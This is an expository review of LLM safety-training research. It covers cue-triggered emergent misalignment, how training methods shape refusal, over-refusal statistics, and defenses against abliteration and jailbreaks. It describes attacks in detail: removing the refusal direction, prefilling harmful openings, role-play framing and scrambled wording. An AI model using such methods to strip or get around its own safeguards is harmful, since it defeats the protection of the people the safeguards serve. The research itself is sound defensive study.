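Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found much the same in practice in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4 percent of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the prompt asked for answers in a format that resembled the code in the training data, the figure was 25 percent, and it was still 22 percent when only 20 percent of the mixture was insecure code.

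The cue controlled when the model misbehaved, but the misbehavior extended to topics unrelated to programming. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning has two effects, a general shift and a set of tendencies that depend on context. Common remedies mainly remove the general shift, so a model can pass ordinary safety tests and still have the context-dependent tendencies.

Further training on harmless data worked better than mixing. After 10,000 harmless examples, a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and 0.41 percent of its answers were misaligned when the cue was present. In a production training system that Dubiński and colleagues cite, safety training on chat conversations eliminated misalignment in chat tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent.

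Another remedy, *inoculation prompting*, adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behavior seem acceptable, so that training is less likely to change the model's general character. The instruction can then become a cue for misaligned behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers written by another model, with an instruction that asked for false answers. When the instruction was present later, 21.6 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 11.6 percent when GPT-4.1 had written the false training answers itself. In some other experiments, instructions with the opposite meaning also triggered the unwanted behavior, so developers can't rely on guessing which instructions will trigger it.

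### Good dispositions can spread too

The same preference for general solutions could make good behavior spread beyond its training examples. Betley and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues in which a fairly small number of harmless examples notably reduced misalignment, even when they came from a narrow task in a different domain. A good disposition that spreads this way would cover situations no developer had listed, which is also Saltzer and Schroeder's main argument for a safe default.

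A little training can damage the Assistant character as well as repair it. GPT-4o had already gone through safety training when 6,000 examples of insecure code changed its behavior on unrelated topics. Its good disposition was general, which made it useful in many situations but did not make it durable.

The mixing experiments also suggest that for good behavior to become general, training should show it across many topics and formats. If a model sees careful behavior only in chat conversations and careless behavior in coding tasks, it can fit both by making caution depend on the format. Showing careful behavior in both removes that option. None of these experiments tested whether the resulting default would survive later fine-tuning.

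## Three post-training methods compared on the same data

Training data can determine whether a disposition becomes general or depends on a cue. The training method may matter too, since different methods can teach a model to refuse the same requests through different internal mechanisms. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested this by training each of three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, with three methods. They examined how the nine resulting models refuse and whether small changes could correct their mistakes.

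### The methods and their data

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to imitate example answers, including refusals. *Reasoning training* does the same, but each example answer begins with an explanation of why the request is harmful or safe. *ORPO* (odds ratio preference optimization) uses pairs of answers. It trains the model to imitate the preferred answer and penalizes it for assigning high probability to the rejected one.

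Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, added the penalty to fix a weakness of imitation. When they fine-tuned a small model only on preferred answers, the rejected answers became more likely as well. If $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the model's average per-token probabilities for the preferred and rejected answers, ORPO minimizes

$$L = L_{\text{imitation}} - \lambda \log \frac{r}{1+r}, \qquad r = \frac{P_+/(1-P_+)}{P_-/(1-P_-)}$$

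where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. If both probabilities are 0.5, then $r$ is 1 and the penalty is 0.69 before weighting. If the rejected answer falls to 0.2, $r$ rises to 4 and the penalty drops to 0.22. The model therefore benefits from making a harmful answer less likely, even if the refusal is no more likely than before.

The three methods' training data matched only in part, although Nguyen and colleagues describe it as fixed. Supervised fine-tuning and reasoning training used the same 16,000 ordinary requests and 4,000 safety prompts, which Hu, Datla and colleagues had assembled for *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026). GPT-4o wrote the explanations for the reasoning version, including why each harmless request was safe. ORPO needs pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so it used 11,179 pairs from the source of the safety prompts. That gave it almost three times as many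 safety examples as the other methods, apparently with none of the ordinary requests to balance them. Any difference between ORPO and the other two methods could therefore come from the data.

### What changed inside the models

The researchers measured the length of the refusal direction at each layer, relative to the model's average activations. They report that in Llama and Qwen, this relative length peaked in the middle layers and declined in later ones after supervised fine-tuning or ORPO. After reasoning training, it rose gradually through the network without a sharp peak. In Gemma, by contrast, it peaked in late layers after ORPO and was high in two separate groups of layers after reasoning training.

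In all three models, the refusal directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one from reasoning training. This is the most consistent evidence that reasoning training produces a different mechanism for refusal. Ordinary refusal doesn't seem to need reasoning. When Hu and colleagues disabled attention heads important for reasoning in three Llama chat models, reasoning accuracy fell by 31 to 42 percent, but the share of safe replies changed by little more than one percentage point.

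Some of the difference may come from reply format. The reasoning-trained Gemma and Qwen models write an explanation before they answer, so at the end of a harmful prompt they are about to explain, while the other models are about to refuse. Format accounts for less of the difference in Llama, whose reasoning-trained version sometimes refused plainly harmful requests without writing any reasoning.

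Nguyen and colleagues copied activations from harmless requests into harmful ones to find which components carry refusal. An effect of 1 means the copied activation moved the model's score all the way to compliance, and a negative effect means the component had been reducing refusal.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reasoning training | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | One attention head, working against refusal (-0.33) | One late MLP (+0.90) | Several MLPs |
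| Gemma | Evenly spread over MLPs and heads | A few MLPs, the strongest working against refusal (-0.44) | Evenly spread over MLPs and heads |
| Qwen | Late MLPs | MLPs, the strongest working against refusal (-0.36) | Late MLPs (up to +0.48) |

Reasoning training gave MLPs the largest role in all three models, but it didn't spread refusal out. In Llama, it concentrated most of the effect in one MLP. The refusal direction can rise gradually across layers even when the mechanism is localized, because the two experiments measure different things.

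The researchers call refusal in Gemma after supervised fine-tuning or ORPO "uniform" and "redundant". It does look fairly uniform, with effects between +0.24 and +0.47 for every component they tested. But if refusal were redundant, changing one component should make little difference, and each change moved the score about a quarter of the way to compliance or more. The effects of the five MLPs and five heads add up to more than twice the gap between refusal and compliance, so they must overlap. The researchers didn't test what happens when only one part is kept, which could settle whether refusal is redundant. Patching alone can't show whether refusal is a default or a gated exception.

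### Attack success and over-refusal

Nguyen and colleagues tested the models on 2,000 disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak dataset and 420 prompts from StrongREJECT, which combines harmful requests with several kinds of attack. They measured over-refusal on 250 harmless requests from XSTest, such as asking where to buy a can of Coke.

| Model and training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal |
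|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama, supervised | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama, reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama, ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma, base | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemma, supervised | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma, reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma, ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen, base | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| Qwen, supervised | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
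| Qwen, reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning did worse than ORPO on every measure in every model, including over-refusal, even though ORPO's training data apparently contained no ordinary requests. Between ORPO and reasoning training, there was a sharp trade-off only in Gemma. With ORPO, Gemma resisted nearly every attack but refused almost a third of the harmless requests. With reasoning training, it refused almost no harmless requests but answered 38.6 percent of the disguised harmful ones. In Llama, ORPO was better than reasoning training on all three measures. In Qwen, ORPO over-refused somewhat more, but the margins of error overlap.

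Reasoning training may reduce over-refusal because it gives the model thousands of examples of why a request is safe. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) proposes that over-refusal may also occur because the model learns to associate stock refusal phrases with surface features of harmful prompts, then produces those phrases whenever a harmless prompt shares those features.

The models' vulnerability also depended on the type of attack. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama complied with 65 percent of harmful requests framed as role-play, and Gemma with roughly 50 to 60 percent of similarly framed requests. Qwen resisted framed requests better but was more vulnerable to encoded text. Nguyen and colleagues link Llama and Gemma's weakness against framing to their reliance on attention heads for refusal. That could explain Llama's weakness, but in Gemma the heads were no more important than the MLPs.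 Qwen's weakness against encoded text was already present in its base model, so it may have little to do with how refusal works. Each type of attack had only 60 prompts.

### Steering the trained models

If refusal has a direction, developers could correct a model by steering along it. Nguyen and colleagues tried this separately in the layers where the refusal direction was relatively longest ("direction" in the table) and the layers where copying activations had the most effect ("effect"). The table shows the results of steering toward refusal at the highest strength they tested. Accuracy is on 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

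| Model and training | Layers steered | Attack success, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, supervised | Direction | 43.2% → 35.2% | 52.5% → 53.0% |
| Gemma, reasoning | Direction | 36.0% → 17.2% | 43.0% → 42.5% |
| Qwen, supervised | Direction | 32.8% → 5.6% | 59.0% → 30.0% |
| Qwen, supervised | Effect | 31.2% → 20.4% | 58.5% → 59.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | Effect | 18.8% → 8.4% | 57.0% → 56.5% |
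| Qwen, reasoning | Both coincide | 32.4% → 30.8% | 64.5% → 59.0% |

Steering more than halved attack success in Gemma after reasoning training and in Qwen after ORPO, with almost no loss of accuracy. It barely helped Qwen after reasoning training, so reasoning training doesn't reliably make a model easier to correct. These are single runs, and even the scores before steering vary between setups. Qwen with ORPO scored 49.5 percent on the knowledge test in one setup and 57.0 percent in the other.

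A moderate push toward refusal hurt Llama's accuracy much more. Accuracy fell from 35.5 to 0 percent after supervised fine-tuning, from 31.5 to 4 percent after reasoning training, and from 28.5 to 0 percent after ORPO. Guessing would score about 25 percent, so the models had mostly stopped giving usable answers. The researchers infer that safety and general knowledge overlap in Llama's activations. But they did not scale the push to the size of each model's activations, so Llama may simply have received a larger push relative to its activations.

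Steering whole layers of Gemma's ORPO version away from refusal lowered over-refusal from 31.6 to 20.4 percent, while attack success rose only from 3.2 to 4.0 percent. Steering a single attention head instead raised over-refusal slightly, from 30.8 to 33.2 percent. In Llama after supervised fine-tuning, the single-head method made the model repeat the question even when the steering strength was zero. The method itself was disrupting the model, so that experiment can't show whether editing the head would have worked.

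### The three-way conflict

From these results, Nguyen and colleagues argue that safe refusal should have three properties and that none of their methods provides all of them:

- Refusal is spread out, so it doesn't depend on a few components.
- Safety is separable from capability, so steering toward safety doesn't make the model less able.
- Developers can correct refusal with small edits, such as a change to one component.

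The paper's criticisms of the methods don't always match these definitions. It criticizes reasoning training because the model has to write out its reasoning as extra text, which none of the definitions covers. It also counts ORPO's over-refusal as a failure of separability, although Gemma trained with ORPO kept its accuracy when steered.

Spreading refusal out makes it harder to correct with small edits as well as harder to attack, mostly because each small change shifts only a fraction of the total. In the ten-alarm version of the toy example, suppose a harmless request wrongly sets off every alarm and totals +3. Repairing one alarm lowers the total to +2.5, and the model still refuses. In the one-alarm version, one repair lowers it to -2, and the model answers.

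The size of an edit also depends on the unit used to measure it. Steering whole layers pushes along only one direction in each layer, yet it reduced over-refusal in Gemma, whereas steering one head did not. However, an attacker could push along the same direction. Correction would be easier to separate from attack if developers could make edits that attackers couldn't, as when a company keeps a model's weights private.

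Separability has no such link to the other two properties. Whichever of the three training methods was used, Gemma kept its accuracy under steering and Llama lost it. In these experiments, separability depended on the model, or perhaps on the strength of the steering, rather than on the training method.

### A pattern in nine models

The three-way conflict is best understood as a pattern in nine models that may not hold for others. The researchers trained each combination of model and method once, and all the models had 8 or 9 billion parameters. When they ran Gemma's ORPO version twice under matched conditions, 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance.

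They also didn't test reasoning and preference training together. Hu and colleagues did, using a form of direct preference optimization (DPO), another method that learns from pairs of answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, average attack success was 9.22 percent after supervised safety training, 5.42 percent after reasoning training, and 0.81 percent after reasoning training followed by their version of DPO. Accuracy on MMLU stayed between 58 and 61 percent. They didn't measure over-refusal or study the mechanism, so the combination might still fail on one of the three properties.

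Small edits can work in some models. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models that seemed ready to refuse while reasoning but lost that tendency just before answering. A sparse set of attention heads suppressed refusal, and switching off 3 percent of the heads cut attack success to below 10 percent. The researchers warn that such edits can damage other abilities and that models may compensate for them. They also fine-tuned two of the models on 700 selected examples, which lowered attack success on direct requests from about 32 percent to 3–5 percent and reduced general accuracy by about one point. A correction can therefore need little training without being confined to one component.

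Preference training doesn't have to cause over-refusal either. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) applied DPO to four models after supervised fine-tuning. Ordinary DPO made all four less safe, the opposite of ORPO's effect in the nine models. The researchers then removed the 5 percent of training pairs that most strongly favored compliance over refusal. In a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, harmful answers fell to 5.1 percent, from 9.0 percent before DPO, while compliance with harmless requests rose from 90.0 to 97.6 percent. The behavior that the preference data rewarded mattered more than the use of preference training itself.

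Bhalla and colleagues also found that all but one of their training methods preserved the function of the original refusal direction. The training method may therefore affect refusal most when a model first learns to refuse, as in the nine models trained from base versions, and less when the model already has a refusal mechanism.

*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods for fine-tuning chat models on new tasks and found that none was safest in every domain. With the most training on math problems, ORPO had the lowest attack success rate, 8.7 percent, but its accuracy was 60.0 percent. Inoculation prompting reached 73.5 percent accuracy with an attack success rate of 9.3 percent. On legal questions, the six methods' average attack success rates were within about half a percentage point of each other.

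The starting model can matter even when the method is the same. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six versions of a model that differed in the last part of their pretraining. The versions refused at similar rates after supervised fine-tuning, but their refusal rates diverged after the same DPO training.

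## Varying and lengthening the wording of refusals

Chat models tend to refuse in stock phrases. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two chat models 330 harmful requests. Llama-2 7B began 96.1 percent of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma 7B began 96.7 percent with "I am unable". This repetition may help explain why removing a single direction so often stops a model from refusing. If so, developers could make refusal harder to remove by changing the wording of refusals in their training examples.

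### Safety training and the first few tokens

The opening words of a reply strongly affect whether the rest is harmful. The base version of Llama-2 7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests. When Qi and colleagues made its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1 percent. A model trained on a lot of ordinary text can already continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can appear to succeed by changing little more than the first few tokens.

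Comparing the chat models with their base versions suggested that safety training had largely changed only the start of their replies. On harmful answers, the two versions' predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. Little therefore stops a chat model from continuing a harmful answer once it has begun one. When a reply already contained the first few tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2's chat version continued it harmfully 42.1 percent of the time. Fine-tuning attacks also changed the model's predictions most at the start of a reply.

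Safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, partly because people rarely write examples in which an assistant starts to help and then refuses. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues add that the training signal is strongest for early tokens and fades later. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives a similar concentration mathematically. Once a reply has begun as a refusal, the base model would mostly continue it as one anyway, so training has little to correct.

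Qi and colleagues tried to fix this by training Llama-2 on 256 examples in which a reply starts to comply and then refuses. The 42.1 percent fell to 2.8 percent, with little loss of general quality, but fine-tuning on harmful data could undo the safety training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as aligned mainly over their first few tokens.

The model's response to harm is shallower than its recognition of harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) measured activations at special tokens inserted into a reply and found that the activations separated harmful from harmless content more clearly as the reply went on.

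### How repeated openings could produce one direction

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, connects stock openings to the refusal direction in OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. The argument starts with the first token of a refusal. Let $h$ be the vector at the end of the network from which the model predicts that token, and let $r$ be the token in the training example. Training tries to raise the probability of $r$, and the change in $h$ that would do this fastest is

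$$w_r - \sum_k p_k w_k$$

where $w_k$ is the vector that the network uses to score token $k$, and $p_k$ is the probability it currently gives that token. The first term pulls $h$ toward the token in the example, and the second pushes it away from what the model already expected. If every refusal begins with "I", the first term is the same in every example. Unless the second term varies a great deal, all the examples then push in roughly the same direction.

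Training changes $h$ only through the weights, so Labunets also measured how a single small training step changed the activations. In the middle of the network, steps toward refusals moved the average activation along the refusal direction, while steps toward compliant answers or random English words moved it the opposite way. The other directions in which activations moved there depended more on the set of requests than on whether the model was learning to refuse.

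These steps started from a model that could already refuse, so they show that refusal training can strengthen the direction, but not that the training created it. Labunets did find that removing the direction had almost no effect before post-training, when the model rarely refused anyway. Removing it had a clear effect after supervised fine-tuning, but that stage also changed many other things.

### Stable rank

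Labunets measures how concentrated a set of vectors is with its *stable rank*, which is roughly the number of directions that the set effectively uses. If the vectors are the rows of a matrix $A$, then

$$\text{sr}(A) = \frac{\|A\|_F^2}{\|A\|_2^2} = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \cdots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The numbers $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \cdots$ are the matrix's singular values. Their squares show how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each of several perpendicular directions, from most to least. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024) explain in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* that the stable rank of a nonzero matrix is at least 1 and never exceeds the ordinary rank, which counts every independent direction, however little of the squared length lies along it. If the squared singular values are 8, 1 and 1, the ordinary rank is 3 but the stable rank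 is 1.25.

For the first tokens of refusals, the stable rank has a simple formula. Represent each of $N$ refusals as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the column for its first token, and call the resulting matrix $E$. Let $c_k$ be the number of refusals that begin with token $k$. Two different columns never have a 1 in the same row, so they are perpendicular, and column $k$ has squared length $c_k$. In other words, $E^\top E$ has the counts on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so the squared singular values are the counts themselves. The counts add up to $N$, which gives

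$$\text{sr}(E) = \frac{N}{c_{\text{top}}} = \frac{1}{f_{\text{top}}}$$

where $c_{\text{top}}$ is the count for the most common first token and $f_{\text{top}}$ is that token's share of all the refusals.

If 90 percent of refusals open with the same token, the stable rank is 1/0.9, or 1.11. With ten equally common openings, it is 10. The stable rank depends only on the share of refusals that use the most common opening, so in the first case it would stay at 1.11 even if the other 10 percent all opened differently.

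Varied phrasing can therefore add less variety than it seems. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) describes safety data with 20 refusal templates, used equally often to keep the model from overfitting to one pattern. Of its nine example templates, seven begin with "I" (counting "I'm") and two with "That". Nine templates in those proportions have a stable rank of 9/7, or about 1.3.

### From first words to inner layers

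The formula describes the words in the training data, but an attacker removes a direction from the model's activations, where the stable rank can be different. The vectors for different opening words may be similar to each other, and the model's existing predictions also affect the training signal. The layers then transform that signal as it passes back through them.

Ipsen and Saibaba show that multiplying a matrix by an invertible one can raise its stable rank to the maximum or lower it to the minimum. Labunets proves that the change is limited if the second matrix, $B$, doesn't stretch some directions much more than others:

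$$\frac{\text{sr}(A)}{\kappa^2} \leq \text{sr}(AB) \leq \kappa^2\, \text{sr}(A)$$

$\kappa$ is the ratio of the most to the least that $B$ stretches any direction. If $\kappa$ is 3, a stable rank of 10 could become anything from about 1.1 to 90, and the range widens with every layer. The theorem also assumes that a layer transforms the signal in the same way for every prompt, which isn't true of real transformers.

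Labunets tested whether varied openings affect the inner layers by pairing 80 harmful requests with refusals that used between 1 and 16 different openings. More openings generally raised the stable rank of the training signal throughout the second half of the network. The signal's stable rank also roughly doubled on its way back from the last layer to the middle. But the stable rank in the middle of the network ranged from 0.5 to 1.9 times that of the opening words, so ten openings don't reliably produce ten directions.

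### Training with varied openings

In the most direct test, a fine-tuning experiment, Labunets trained OLMo-2-1B to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 equally common openings. To compare the five models fairly, he measured each one as soon as it refused at least 60 percent of the questions. With more openings, the activations had a higher stable rank, and removing the refusal direction stopped fewer refusals. He also followed two of the models throughout training. Removing the direction reduced refusals by at most 55 percentage points in the model with 8 openings and 37.5 points in the model with 16.

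With 40 questions, that is a difference of seven refusals. The effect of removal also peaked early in training and then faded in both models, so the result depends on when the test is run as well as on the number of openings. Using harmless questions made it possible to study refusals as the model learned them, but the model may have learned to refuse questions about chemistry rather than dangerous questions. Labunets tested only one small model and one attack, which removes a single direction. An attacker who removed several directions might do better against this kind of model.

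Varying the wording of refusals might not change how the model decides to refuse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that steering a model along different refusal directions changed the style of its refusals, but that the different kinds of refusal shared a large common component. If varied openings all depend on one earlier decision to refuse, an attacker could still target that decision.

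Varying the wording also reduces over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same 256 harmful requests with differently worded replies, then tested it on two sets of harmful requests and two of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Replies in the safety training | Harmless requests answered (two sets) | Harmful requests answered (two sets) |
|---|---|---|
| One refusal format, then an explanation | 39%, 41% | 2%, 2% |
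| Fifteen varied refusals, then an explanation | 55%, 55% | 2%, 2% |
| Explanation only | 71%, 60% | 2%, 6% |

Even a fixed opening as innocuous as "Thank you for asking!" led the model to refuse more harmless requests than an explanation alone did. Repeating the same wording therefore seems to contribute to these refusals. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) also argues that models trained on standard refusal phrases learn to rely on superficial cues.

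Moving the refusal from the beginning of the reply to the end also raised the share of harmless requests answered, from 39 to 60 percent on the first set and from 41 to 54 percent on the second. None of these experiments tested whether the refusals were harder to remove.

### Explaining before declining

Lengthening a refusal can change how the reply opens and move the explicit refusal later. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) trained models to give *extended refusals*, which consist of a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical reason. Asked how to fake an email address for a scam, for example, the model first describes what email spoofing is and then declines to explain how to do it. Because the reply begins with the topic, its first words vary from one request to the next.

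The researchers used GPT-4o to write extended refusals for 4,289 harmful requests and added 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. They fine-tuned three chat models on this data, then removed the refusal direction from each fine-tuned model and its original version. The table shows refusal on 550 harmful questions and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, before and after removal.

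| Model | Refusal | Accuracy | Coherent replies after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, original | 100% → 20.7% | 47.5% → 46.8% | 100% |
| Llama-2 7B, extended | 100% → 92.7% | 46.4% → 41.8% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, original | 93.1% → 15.1% | 65.6% → 64.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, extended | 100% → 90.9% | 65.0% → 64.5% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, original | 93.8% → 13.6% | 60.9% → 59.6% | 100% |
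| Qwen2.5 1.5B, extended | 100% → 96.7% | 59.6% → 54.4% | 96.2% |

Removing the direction lowered refusal rates by 78 to 80 points in the original models but by no more than about 9 in the extended ones. A second automated judge gave similar results, with the extended models' refusal rates between 89.3 and 94.6 percent after removal. The training lowered accuracy by about one point or less in two models and by 1.3 points in the third. In two of the three extended models, removing the direction lowered accuracy by roughly another five points, so an attacker would also have a less capable model.

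Some of the surviving refusals may not be real, because the judge sorted replies into safe and unsafe, and a garbled reply can count as safe. Even if every incoherent reply from the extended Llama model had been counted as a refusal, its true refusal rate would be about 82 percent, still far above the original model's 20.7 percent. Replies that give only the neutral overview are harder to account for, because they are coherent and safe but don't refuse.

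Abu Shairah and colleagues believe that extended refusals spread the safety signal over many directions, but they didn't measure this directly, and other explanations are possible. They compared the models trained on extended refusals with the original chat models, but not with models given the same amount of extra training on short refusals, so some of the benefit could come from training on thousands more harmful requests. The point at which the direction is measured could also matter. At the end of the prompt, an extended-refusal model is about to describe a topic, not to refuse, much like a model that reasons before it decides. A direction measured there might miss whatever makes the model decline a few sentences later.

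The spreading explanation has some indirect support. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) found that training stages that concentrated safety in a narrow style of refusal were vulnerable to the same attack.

### Tests that extended refusals have not faced

The evidence for extended refusals is narrow. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) survey such defenses in *INSEP* and list the original evaluation as covering one attack, with no competing defenses, no repeated training runs and no measure of over-refusal. The missing over-refusal test matters because a model that learns to lecture before declining might also lecture people who ask harmless questions. Newer attacks remove several directions instead of one, which would suit them to a refusal signal spread over several directions.

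Defenses that do well in narrow tests often do worse in broad ones. Brugere and colleagues tested six earlier defenses, not including extended refusals, against five attacks on up to eight models. They scored each defended model on safety, reply quality and general knowledge. Each of the six scored below the undefended model in at least one case. Their own defense, which makes harmful and harmless requests look more alike along the refusal direction, had the best average score on every model.

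Even that defense didn't protect the model from fine-tuning. After a short fine-tuning attack on a small Llama model, the harm score with each of the seven defenses was within 0.07 of the undefended model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither Labunets nor Abu Shairah and colleagues tested a fine-tuning attack.

### A broader exception

In the toy example, both methods are meant to replace one alarm with several. The constant stays at -2, so a harmful request that sets off no alarm still gets an answer. Having several alarms also doesn't guarantee redundancy. Coalson and Hong aim for redundancy more directly by training a model to refuse while its existing refusal directions are suppressed.

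Extended refusals still depend on the model distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Abu Shairah and colleagues measured the distance between the average activations for the two kinds of request. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, removing the refusal direction left 62 percent of that distance in the original model and 87 percent in the extended one. They think this explains why the extended model still refuses. If so, the protection would fail whenever the model doesn't detect the harm, as Phi-4-mini's protection did when Frank disguised requests with a cipher.

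Neither the extended-refusal data nor the examples in Labunets's experiment train a model to hold back when it can't tell whether a request is dangerous, which a cautious default would require. In the extended-refusal data, every refusal follows a harmful request and every ordinary instruction gets a helpful answer. In Labunets's experiment, the model learned to refuse a particular set of chemistry questions.

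## Fail-closed alignment

Coalson and Hong's method, fail-closed alignment, trains a model so that its refusal doesn't depend on a single direction. They find a direction that carries refusal, block it, and train the model to refuse without it. Then they find another direction, train again with both blocked, and continue this way for up to ten rounds.

### Several features without a backup

The several refusal directions in ordinary chat models don't seem to back each other up. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) constructed refusal directions for Llama-3-8B in several ways and measured how often attacks succeeded after removing those directions. The rate was 92.5 percent for the standard difference in means, 90.6 percent for a method that produces mutually perpendicular directions, and 46.8 percent for one that looks for directions that work independently. If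 the directions backed each other up, the model should have kept refusing each time. Refusal in this model looks more like Heimersheim and Nanda's gate that needs both A and B.

In the four models where Coalson and Hong found the same weakness, removing one direction raised attack success from at most 2.5 percent to between 60 and 92 percent.

Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get harmful requests answered, exploit this weakness without direct access to the model's internals. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, studied four kinds of jailbreak in three models. All four shifted the model's activations along the refusal direction, away from refusal. When the researchers restored the activations along that direction to their usual value for harmful requests, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working.

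Coalson and Hong ran a similar test on a version of Gemma-2-9B that had extra refusal training but still complied with 82 percent of requests with scrambled word order. The scrambling suppressed the refusal direction by 96 percent. Restoring the direction cut attack success to zero, while adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80 percent. Refusal in that model therefore fails open, and a change in wording can trigger the failure.

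### Training with one direction blocked

If jailbreaks work by suppressing the refusal direction, developers can imitate them in training by removing it. Yu and colleagues call their version *ReFAT* (refusal feature adversarial training). They train the model to refuse harmful requests while removing the refusal direction from its activations part of the time. They also train it to answer harmless requests normally. Because training changes the direction, they estimate it again every few steps. They remove the direction only during training.

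With its refusal direction removed, Llama-3-8B had an attack success rate of 53.3 percent before ReFAT and 10.4 percent afterward. The rate fell from 85.6 to 21.1 percent in Mistral-7B and from 92.8 to 18.8 percent in Gemma-7B. Training on the same refusals without blocking the direction left the rates at 50.8, 70.0 and 44.2 percent, so most of the protection came from the blocking. ReFAT still failed on some jailbreaks that led the model to answer in Italian or slang. The researchers estimated the direction from ordinary English instructions, which may not capture how the model represents harm in other kinds of language.

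*DeepRefusal*, by Xie and colleagues, estimates a single refusal direction before training. During training, it blocks that direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens, and it also teaches the model to refuse after a reply has started harmfully. In their tests on Llama-3-8B, removing the refusal direction from the trained model led to harmful answers 0.2 percent of the time. Coalson and Hong measured 16.0 percent for the same defense, and 37.5 percent when they searched for a more effective direction to remove. As the probability of blocking rose from 0 to 1, the share of harmless requests the model refused rose from 20.0 to 49.5 percent. Xie and colleagues chose a probability of 0.5, which gave a rate of 28.5 percent.

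The two methods' results conflict on whether to keep updating the refusal direction during training. When Xie and colleagues kept updating it in their own method, attacks that removed the direction from the trained model succeeded 75.8 percent of the time. Coalson and Hong couldn't reliably reproduce ReFAT's results and left the method out of their comparison, so ReFAT's published figures deserve some caution.

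Both methods block only one direction at a time, which lets the model move refusal to another single direction. Brugere and colleagues make the related criticism that this kind of robustness is tied to the estimate used in training, and that an attacker can make a new one.

### Latent adversarial training

Developers can also train against disturbances without choosing a direction in advance. *Latent adversarial training* (LAT) searches for whichever small change to the activations would do the most damage, then trains the model to withstand it. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, aimed these changes at specific harmful replies. Let $f$ be the part of the network before the disturbance and $g$ the part after it. For a harmful request $x$, the two steps are

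$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x) + \delta),\, y_{\text{harmful}}\big), \qquad \min_\theta\, L\big(g(f(x) + \delta^*),\, y_{\text{refusal}}\big)$$

where $L$ is low when the model finds a reply likely, $\epsilon$ limits the size of the disturbance, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The search looks for the disturbance $\delta^*$ that makes a harmful reply most likely. Training then makes a refusal likely in spite of it.

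Combined with a similar method that disturbs the model's input, latent adversarial training (LAT) cut the success rate of one strong automated attack on Llama-3-8B from 19.7 to 0.9 percent. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 63.8 to 61.3 percent.

But a model can withstand disturbances without having a backup. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of a Llama-2 7B model trained with an earlier form of LAT, which doesn't target particular harmful replies. The training concentrated refusal, although they had expected it to spread refusal out. Two directions accounted for about 74 percent of the variation in how harmful and harmless requests differed, compared with about 54 percent in the original model. When they removed each model's own refusal direction, the LAT model refused 16.9 percent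 of harmful requests and the original refused 20.4 percent, a difference within the margin of error.

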